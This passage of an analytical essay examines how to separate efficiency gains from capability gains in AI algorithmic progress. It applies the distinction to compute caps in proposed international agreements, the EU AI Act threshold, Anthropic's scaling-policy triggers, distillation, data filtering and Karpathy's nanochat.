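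The 9% may also be too high because it equates gains in staff output with gains in research effort. Research also depends on compute, so the effect on research should be smaller, as Cunningham and colleagues note. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour has a weight of one third, a fourfold gain in its output raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point, which is below both thresholds.

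The scale problem also affects the third term. If new algorithms help mainly at large scale, capability can respond differently to efficiency than to compute, and the figure of 6.5 applies only to compute.

An appendix treats efficiency in training and in running as separate quantities. Better training makes AI systems more capable, while cheaper running gives the laboratory more AI labour, and each kind of progress can speed up the other. Their contributions add, so cheaper running could push the total above 1 when better training alone falls short. If better training contributes 0.8, for example, cheaper running needs to contribute more than 0.2. Two laboratories with the same total could depend on very different kinds of progress, and a single r can't show the difference.

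Evidence from METR suggests that the running-cost channel is weak at present. In METR's test, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first but made almost no progress after spending reached a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one optimisation task, so they are weak evidence about research in general.

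### Experiments that would separate the causes

Several of these biases arise because compute, staff and software all grew at once in the historical data. Cunningham and colleagues ask for measurements of algorithmic efficiency at several scales, which could be used to estimate γ. Suppose a laboratory trains models with the methods of 2020 and 2026 at 10¹⁸, 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP. If the newer methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of 20 at every scale, γ is zero. If the factors are 20, 60 and 180, the saving triples with every hundredfold increase in compute, and γ is about 0.24. The laboratory could then estimate how much of its past software growth came from compute.

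To separate the effects of labour and compute, they suggest giving research teams random amounts of each. This would be expensive, so they also propose varying AI labour instead of human labour, or surveying managers. Managers would be asked how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. If a manager expects 1.3 times the progress from doubling either one and 1.7 times from doubling both, the two inputs contribute independently. If the answers are 1.1, 1.1 and 1.7, doubling one input adds little unless the other doubles too, and r for researchers alone is much lower than r for researchers and compute together.

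They want a randomised trial to estimate the value of capability by measuring how much productivity rises with it. The trial could give some teams the newest model and others its predecessor. This would replace the least certain term in their calibration with a measurement and test Forethought's assumption about how many copies a better model is worth. Running the newest model at lower cost for a third group would show whether the same money raises productivity more when spent on capability or on extra copies.

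Even with better measures of software progress, the growth of research effort would remain uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much laboratories spend running AI for their own research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If internal coding made up even 5% of research spending, total research effort over those months would have grown about 1.4 times as fast as Cunningham and colleagues assume. Unless software progress sped up too, the estimated return to research would fall from 1 to about 0.7.

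## What the distinction changes for limits on training compute

A legal cap on training runs limits their physical compute, but software keeps improving. The cap therefore weakens as fast as effective compute grows in runs of the permitted size, and that growth depends on whether better methods still help at that size.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international AI agreements, lists four proposals that would ban training runs above a stated size. The limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. If software improves 3× a year, then in a little over six years a 10²⁴ FLOP run could achieve what takes 10²⁷ FLOP now.

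### A cap after five years

Suppose governments ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and training methods become three times as efficient each year. If every gain holds at every scale, a run at the cap after five years has 3⁵, or 243, times as much effective compute as one when the cap began. If half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, appears only in runs above the cap, the multiplier is the square root of 243, or about 16.

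| | All gains hold at the cap | Half the log gain needs larger runs |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute of a capped run after five years (FLOP) | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Years until a capped run matches 10²⁶ FLOP with the original methods | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| Five-year multiplier if methods improve 10× a year instead | 100,000 | 316 |

The largest training runs of 2025 used about 10²⁶ FLOP, so the cap keeps developers below that level for about four years in one case and more than eight in the other.

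Governments would also have to monitor chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if training efficiency triples each year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024. *The Closing Window* treats this drop in the number of chips needed as a separate problem from the cap. Developers using monitored clusters can train better models within the limit, so governments have to lower it. Meanwhile, clusters too small for anyone to monitor become large enough to train a dangerous model.

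A fixed cap on training compute weakens as new methods let developers train more capable models with the same compute, which is a capability gain. Efficiency gains make small clusters more dangerous, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. The two gains differ in size if a new method has a steeper scaling curve, as the transformer did. A government that left its cap at 10²² FLOP after the switch from LSTMs to transformers would in effect have raised it about 3,200-fold. But it would have had to lower the cap only 340-fold to hold models to the capability that LSTMs reached under the original cap.

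### Restricting research as well as compute

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the strictest of the four proposals. It calls for a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which would have been illegal under the agreement. Nobody could keep a cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000, outside monitored sites.

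An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about four years to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. They could get the same result in three months if training methods became 16 times more efficient, or in six days if the gain were 243-fold. Even three months is too short to protect against someone training in secret.

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on AI algorithms too, although they call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea. They give three reasons. The compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so without restrictions ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Progress also comes in jumps, such as the transformer, which they estimate was a 7.2× efficiency gain, or about two years of progress. Finally, an approach other than deep learning might need far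 less compute.

Forethought argues that scale dependence weakens the case for these restrictions. It puts the efficiency gain up to 2025 at 21,400× with growing compute and 155× at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. This implies that about half of the gain on a logarithmic scale needed larger runs, as in the table's right-hand column. If so, a hard cap would last longer than the threefold rate implies, and governments would have less need to ban research.

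How much a slowdown in algorithmic progress helps depends on how long the cap has to last. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could continue for decades. Over twenty years, efficiency gains of 3× a year compound to a factor of about 3.5 billion. Halving the rate of progress reduces that to its square root, which is still 59,000. Forethought's argument works better for a pause of a few years. *The Closing Window* predicts that governments will need some restrictions on research if they want to restrain AI for more than a few months, and halving the rate of progress would only double that period.

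The estimate of one half is also doubtful for a cap this high, because 10¹⁸ FLOP is a millionth of 10²⁴. A newly discovered method with a steep scaling curve could immediately produce a large gain at 10²⁴ FLOP. Extrapolated to that size, the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers is about 1,200×, or more than six years of progress at 3× a year, though that number could be badly wrong. Scale dependence therefore weakens the argument from steady progress and strengthens the one from sudden jumps.

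Restricting compute may also slow algorithmic progress because, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out, researchers need compute to develop and test new algorithms. But a cap on the size of each run does not limit how many runs a laboratory can do. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP per run and 10²⁶ FLOP to spend in a year, a laboratory could train 100 models at the cap, each a full-scale test of a new method. Without the cap, it might have spent the whole budget on one model. A cap alone could therefore increase the number of full-scale experiments. Scher and colleagues' proposal largely prevents this, because inspectors would check that runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP use only approved methods.

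### Slowing algorithms while compute grows

The opposite policy is to let training runs grow and try to slow algorithmic progress. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a plan that aims to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). As Forethought describes the plan, training runs would grow from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035 while algorithmic progress slowed.

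Forethought thinks scale dependence makes this harder. As runs grow, a scale-dependent method's advantage grows until researchers can hardly miss it. If nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, a well-built one might beat an LSTM by 1,000× and a badly built one by 100×, which someone would still notice. Larger runs may also make new kinds of improvement possible.

A method that saved only a sixth of the compute at 10²⁶ FLOP would give a gain of 1.2×, which a laboratory could easily overlook or attribute to better tuning. If the method's advantage grew with scale as fast as the transformer's did over the LSTM, the gain at 10³² FLOP would be about 57×.

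However, a developer who discovers a new method may not be allowed to use it. If an algorithm helps only in enormous runs, a developer needs an enormous cluster to benefit, and governments can monitor those clusters most easily. Regulators could refuse to approve a run that used the new method. So Forethought's argument is convincing about discovery but less convincing about use, at least while regulators can tell which algorithm a run uses.

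### Distillation and better data under a cap

Even if new architectures did not improve models trained below the cap, developers could still improve those models by distilling larger ones that already exist. In the DistilBERT example, the student used 3% of the teacher's compute. At that ratio, a student trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would nearly match a teacher trained with 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Distillation doesn't by itself defeat a cap on training compute meant to prevent systems more capable than any that exist, because a student model can't surpass its teacher through distillation. But it undermines from the start a cap meant to stop small developers from reproducing today's best models.

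Better data has no such ceiling. Patel and Han measured a 12-fold gain from better text over six years at 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is equivalent to about eightfold over five years, half the 16-fold gain in the worked example. The gain may be smaller in runs near the cap, since filtering seems to help small models most. But for the same reason, a low cap would keep developers at the scales where filtering is most useful. Developers could also use existing models to write new training data. This would take chips and time, but it would not necessarily count towards a limit on training, because Scher and colleagues would permit continued use of existing models.

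*Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for getting frontier capabilities while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and using more inference compute than would normally be optimal. Using more inference compute takes no extra training compute. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For a model pre-trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that is less than 10²³ FLOP. MIRI's proposal caps post-training separately, but at 10²³ FLOP, so fine-tuning of this kind would still be legal.

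Scale-independent algorithms are therefore a weaker argument against a compute cap than a steady 3× gain a year would imply, but developers can also get around a cap through distillation, data and inference. None of these depends on discovering a new architecture, so a ban on algorithm research that didn't cover them would leave much of the problem in place.

### A threshold in physical FLOP

Some thresholds trigger legal duties instead of a ban. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act counts physical operations, so two models trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in different years both fall below the threshold, even if the later one is far more capable. According to *Beyond Training*, the threshold also does not account for inference.

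If training efficiency improves 3× a year, a developer could match the performance of a 10²⁵-FLOP run with about 10²⁴ FLOP two years later and avoid the presumption. Growing budgets also bring more runs above the threshold, including some that are no longer close to the frontier. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

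The European Commission can change the threshold without going through the full legislative process, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that this leaves open how experts would choose the new one. If regulators want the threshold to keep covering the same capability, they need to know how fast developers catch up with old capabilities, including through distillation. The published range of 3× to 60× a year would lower a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to between 3 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²³ after one year. After five years, the low end of the range gives 4 × 10²². The high end gives about 10¹⁶, which no regulator could enforce, since it is less than a ten-thousandth of the compute for the small language model of 2020.

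A threshold in effective compute would, in principle, adjust automatically for efficiency gains, but someone would have to choose a reference method and estimate each new model's gain relative to it. A threshold in physical FLOP has a considerable advantage for a legal duty, because a developer can add up the FLOP and usually knows the total before training begins.

### Effective compute in Anthropic's policy

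Anthropic used effective compute as a trigger in a voluntary policy on when to test its models for dangerous capabilities. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment if a model reached at least four times the effective compute of the last model assessed this way. Anthropic defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what would come from multiplying the baseline model's training compute by K.

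This definition was based on performance, so Anthropic didn't have to decide how much of an improvement came from more chips and how much from better methods. It also measured each gain at the scale of the actual model rather than applying a multiplier from small experiments. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3× a year, effective compute grows 9× a year and reaches the fourfold trigger after about seven and a half months. A fourfold trigger based on physical FLOP would be reached after about 15 months.

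The policy also had a second trigger, six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic counted these in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect, and it called measuring effective compute an open research question. An earlier version of the policy required a sixfold safety margin between the models Anthropic tested and dangerous capabilities. Anthropic later acknowledged that its techniques couldn't predict such a margin with confidence, and dropped the requirement in October 2024.

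Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, no longer includes the fourfold trigger. Anthropic now commits to reporting on its models' risks every three to six months, and to publishing a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. The policy sets no numerical threshold for that judgement. The new rule can account for post-training, which effective compute couldn't, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

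The idea remains in a footnote to the threshold for automated AI research. A doubling in the pace of AI progress can meet that threshold if it is due in substantial part to automation. In the footnote's example, a normal year brings threefold growth in compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, for a 9× "effective scaleup". Twice that pace would mean about 81× in a year. If compute still grew only threefold, software would have to supply the other 27×, which is three normal years of software progress in one.

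## Four ways to draw the line, tested on cases

Two laboratories could each improve their software 27-fold in a year, one by reducing the compute that existing models need and the other by building models that nobody could build before. Telling these cases apart requires a rule that separates efficiency gains from capability gains. People debating effective compute use at least four such rules, which often classify the same improvement differently.

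### The criteria

Each rule compares a new method with a reference method. As before, f(C) is the factor by which the new method reduces the compute needed to match the reference method at compute C.

Under the slope test, an improvement is an efficiency gain if f(C) is the same at every scale, so that the performance curve moves left without changing shape. It is a capability gain if f(C) grows with C, so that the curve gets steeper, and it is neither if f(C) shrinks as C grows.

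Under the catch-up test, an improvement is an efficiency gain if the reference method could reach the same performance with some finite amount of compute, and a capability gain otherwise.

The frontier test depends on the largest training budget and the best performance to date. An improvement is an efficiency gain if it reaches the best performance, or a lower level of performance, with less compute than before. It is a capability gain if it beats the best performance without exceeding the largest budget, and the same improvement can be both.

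The resource test drops the two labels and records what the improvement saves: chip time, training operations, running cost or research labour.

| Improvement | Slope test | Catch-up test | Frontier test | Resource test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster kernel | Efficiency in chip-hours, no gain in FLOP | Efficiency | Both, if the budget is in chip-hours | Chip time |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | Capability above about 10¹⁹ FLOP | Efficiency | Both | Training operations and running cost |
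| Mixture-of-experts | Disputed | Efficiency | Both | Training operations and running cost, but needs more memory |
| Distillation | Neither, since the gain stops at the teacher's level | Efficiency | Efficiency | Running cost, and training operations if the teacher already exists |
| Reasoning training | Probably capability | Depends on the task and the number of attempts | Both | Training operations, but raises running cost |
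| Better data | Neither for filtering, unknown for other kinds | Efficiency for small runs, capability once the old text runs out | Both, up to some budget | Training operations, often at the cost of more labour |

The frontier test separates distillation from the other cases, but it classifies nearly all of those as both efficiency gains and capability gains. This overlap is the original argument for treating efficiency and capability as one quantity. The result also depends on whether one measures the compute budget in chip-hours or FLOP. A faster kernel lets a laboratory train a better model in the same number of chip-hours, but not with the same number of FLOP.

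The slope test and the catch-up test disagree most clearly about Chinchilla rebalancing. In the loss formula assumed in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the part of the loss due to limited data falls as D^(−0.28), where D is the number of training tokens. Under the older Kaplan rule, D grows with compute C only as C^0.27, so at very large scales the loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.076) (0.28 × 0.27 = 0.076). With the best split between parameters and tokens, it falls as C^(−0.154). The exponent doubles, so the slope test makes this a capability gain. But the loss under the older rule approaches the same floor, so a developer using that rule could always catch up with more compute, and the catch-up test makes it an efficiency gain.

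How the slope test classifies mixture-of-experts models depends on which experiments one believes. The test counts a constant twofold gain as an efficiency gain and a gain that grows with compute as a capability gain.

### A filter that helps and then hurts

Whether data filtering counts as an efficiency gain or a capability gain depends on the compute budget. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept about half of the text and the strictest kept 2.1%. They then trained increasingly large models on each version for increasingly long runs, repeating the text as needed.

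The unfiltered text gave the worst models with little compute and the best models with the most compute. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, seemed unlikely ever to do better on unfiltered text than on any of the four looser selections. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered text than on all five selections once they had trained for long enough.

If the filter is the new method, its gain is above 1 at small budgets and below 1 at large ones. If dropping the filter is the new method, it wastes compute at small budgets but eventually gives a lower loss than Mohri and colleagues got from the filtered text with any model size or length of training they tried. If the filtered text really has reached its limit, dropping the filter is a capability gain under the catch-up test, even though it requires no invention.

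The budget at which this happens depends on the supply of text. For the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that training on unfiltered text could beat using one standard filter at about 10³⁰ FLOP, thousands of times the compute of the largest runs of 2025. The prediction extrapolates far beyond the samples tested, which had at most 10 billion tokens. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found a similar reversal with a filter that kept about 10% of a collection of images and captions. The filter helped at first, but its advantage shrank as training continued and the model saw the same examples dozens of times. With ten times as much data to start from, the reversal might come much later.

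Changing the data can also change the slope for one domain. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tests filters meant to make a model worse in a chosen domain. When models are trained on filtered text, their loss in that domain falls more slowly as compute grows, so the compute penalty from filtering increases with scale. A benchmark that leaves out the domain would not measure this penalty.

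### Last year's student as the reference

How much distillation helps depends on the baseline. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes argues that distillation is the main reason running costs keep falling. A commenter objected that distillation gives a large gain only once, when developers start using it, and that small models then improve only as fast as the large models they are distilled from.

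Byrnes replied with an example in which one developer distils an older Claude model into a model with 100 billion parameters, and another distils a newer Claude model into one with 40 billion. The two distilled models may score the same, because the newer Claude is a better teacher and this makes up for the smaller size. The smaller model costs about 40% as much to run.

This answers the part of the objection about falling costs, but the commenter is right that the technique has not improved. Both students benefit from distillation if the reference method is training a small model without a teacher. Measured against last year's distillation, however, the technique's gain is a factor of 1, meaning no improvement, and the saving comes entirely from the better teacher. A forecaster who credits the saving to distillation may expect it to continue even if progress on the largest models stops.

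### Five categories instead of two

Byrnes sorts progress in language models into five categories. The last column of this table gives the criterion that each comes closest to.

| Category | Byrnes's estimate | Closest criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithms | Probably under 10× since 2018, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla rebalancing | Resource test (training operations) |
| Methods that allow long context windows | Important, but no figure | Catch-up test |
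| Optimisations for particular chips and training setups | Perhaps 20× over a careless first version and 3× some months later, with a ceiling | Resource test (chip time) |
| Data, including distillation | No general figure | None |
| Human feedback, reasoning, images, tools | "Not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'" | Catch-up test |

The classification separates throughput gains from savings in training operations, a distinction missing from most published multipliers. But it sorts some improvements by their effect and others by their cause, so an improvement can belong in two categories. Distillation, for example, is in the data category because it uses a teacher model's outputs, but its main effect is to lower running costs. Reasoning training needs both a new learning method and a supply of checkable problems.

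The figure for learning algorithms is a rough guess. Byrnes says he is not an expert, and he raised it from 3–5× to 10× in a revision that also added techniques suggested by readers. The ceiling on optimisations has better support. A commenter listed large training runs and other tests from 2019 to 2025 in which the chips ran at 30% to 55% of their peak speed, with no steady improvement. Engineers worked hard on throughput in those years, but much of that work only offset the difficulty of connecting more chips.

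For this reason Byrnes doubts Dario Amodei's guess that software improves about 4× a year. Suppose a new chip runs faster when it uses less precise arithmetic, and engineers adapt the training program to use it, which cuts the cost of training by a factor of 1.3. Anthropic might count that as a software gain, while an outsider would count it as better hardware. Combining Anthropic's software estimate with the outsider's hardware estimate would then count the gain twice. Byrnes suspects that much of the 4× comes from such cases, but he has no breakdown of Anthropic's gains to confirm this. A commenter also pointed out that Amodei was describing the current rate, not the average since 2018.

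Another reader objected to the last category because human feedback and reasoning training let a small model match a larger one trained without them, so one can measure their value in compute. The same reader said these methods enabled abilities that were "far out of reach" for GPT-3 and GPT-4. Both statements are true if those abilities were out of reach only at the budgets of the time. If they were out of reach at any budget, the methods have a compute equivalent for some tasks but not others.

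### GPT-2 for $73

Byrnes checks his categories against nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, which cost about $43,000. Nanochat matches GPT-2's average score on 22 benchmarks after about three hours of training on eight H100s, which costs about $73. Karpathy's account, *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, attributes the 600-fold saving to better hardware, software, algorithms and data, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

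Byrnes does divide it, using the rough factors for hardware, learning algorithms, optimisations and data given earlier. Over seven years, the yearly rate of progress depends on which of these one includes:

| What the rate includes | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 600× | 2.5× |
| All software | 100× | 1.9× |
| Learning algorithms and data | 40× | 1.7× |
| Learning algorithms only | 5× | 1.3× |

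These rates show how much the definition matters, but the factors behind them are guesses, so they show only that Byrnes's categories could account for the total. The sixfold hardware gain comes from compounding a general trend of 30% a year over seven years, and the actual difference between the two machines may be larger or smaller. A commenter doubted that optimisation could have contributed much, because TPUs run large matrix multiplications at about 95% of their peak speed and GPUs at about 60%.

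The factor for data also depends on the test. Nanochat learned from educational web pages and GPT-2 from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning. Byrnes would be shocked if the better text had not helped a great deal. A later change to nanochat's dataset, in March 2026, supports him. It cut training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, a further gain of about 1.4×.

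Nanochat only matches a model from 2019, so under the frontier test the 600-fold saving is purely an efficiency gain. The saving is not evidence that the same methods would improve today's largest models by as much.

### Dividing the credit between data and algorithms

Several of Byrnes's readers objected to separating data from algorithms at all. One pointed out that the problems used in reasoning training would be useless if nobody had invented the training method. Synthetic data is also hard to separate from algorithms. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go from games it played against itself, so its algorithm produced its data. Another reader noted that an algorithm selected the educational web pages in FineWeb-Edu, the dataset nanochat used.

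Suppose a reasoning method and a set of suitable problems have no effect separately, but together are worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Someone who adds them one at a time will credit the whole gain to whichever they add second. More careful measurement would not settle which one deserves the credit, because the entire gain depends on both.

In ordinary pre-training the problem is less severe, because the gains from model recipes and data in Patel and Han's experiment were mostly independent. But when the gains are measured in compute, the split still depends on which is credited first. They report yearly gains of 1.24× from model recipes, 1.51× from data and 1.57× from both together. If both separate gains start from the 2019 baseline, crediting data first leaves only about 4% a year for model recipes, while crediting model recipes first leaves 27% a year for data.

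Data contributes more in either order, so the objection doesn't overturn Patel and Han's main conclusion. The objection is much stronger for reasoning training and synthetic data, which they did not test.

Without an experiment of this kind, people can attribute the same result to either algorithms or data. A commenter observed that DeepMind's Gopher models from 2021 match two model families from 2023 on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute, and took this as evidence of better algorithms. Byrnes thinks the cause could equally be Gopher's training data, which contained about 20 times as much text from books. Training models with each recipe on the other's data would help settle the question.

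### A fuller report than one multiplier

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues distinguish a compute-equivalent gain function, which gives the gain at every scale, from a multiplier, which gives it at one. They conclude that a single measure of FLOP efficiency captures only part of algorithmic progress and that researchers should also consider stability, capability and the cost of deployment. Their formulas are detailed enough to fill in a fuller report for Chinchilla rebalancing:

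| Item | Chinchilla rebalancing |
|---|---|
| Reference method | The Kaplan rule for dividing compute between parameters and data |
| Task | Predicting text, calculated from a fitted loss formula |
| Gain by scale of the reference run | 2.6× at 10¹⁶ FLOP, 1× at 10¹⁹, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²², 18× at 10²⁴ |
| Compute the old rule needs to match the new one at 10²⁴ FLOP | About 160 times as much |
| Model size at 10²⁴ FLOP | 41 billion parameters instead of 1.2 trillion |
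| Training data at 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 trillion tokens instead of 140 billion |

A summary would usually give one of the figures in the third row. Someone reproducing a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP under the older rule would need the 18× figure, while someone comparing the best models each rule can produce with that budget would need the 160× figure. A forecaster counting how many copies a laboratory can run needs to know that the new model has about a thirtieth of the parameters, so generating each token takes about 1/29 as much compute. A developer short of text needs to know that the new rule uses 29 times as much of it.

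Stability should have its own entry because a multiplier measured on successful runs leaves out the runs that fail. For example, AdamW's measured saving over the older SGD optimiser is 1.67-fold, but Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found it almost impossible to scale up a transformer trained using SGD with batches of more than 128 examples. Large runs need big batches to keep many chips busy, so AdamW's practical advantage could be much greater than 1.67-fold.

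For reasoning training, most of the entries would be blank. Epoch AI cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curve, which suggests that the gain depends on scale. Forethought explains that a complete measurement would be difficult because reinforcement learning comes after several other stages of training, each of which can affect the result. The main benefit of reinforcement learning may also be on problems unlike those in the training data, and Forethought knows of no agreed way to measure that. A report could still state the base model, the tasks, the number of attempts and the tokens used per answer, which would let a reader work out the running cost.

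Measuring gains at several scales is cheap for small models. The final experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* took three days on eight chips of a type released in 2017. At frontier scale, a single run with an outdated method could cost as much as a new product, and a laboratory would have little reason to pay for it.
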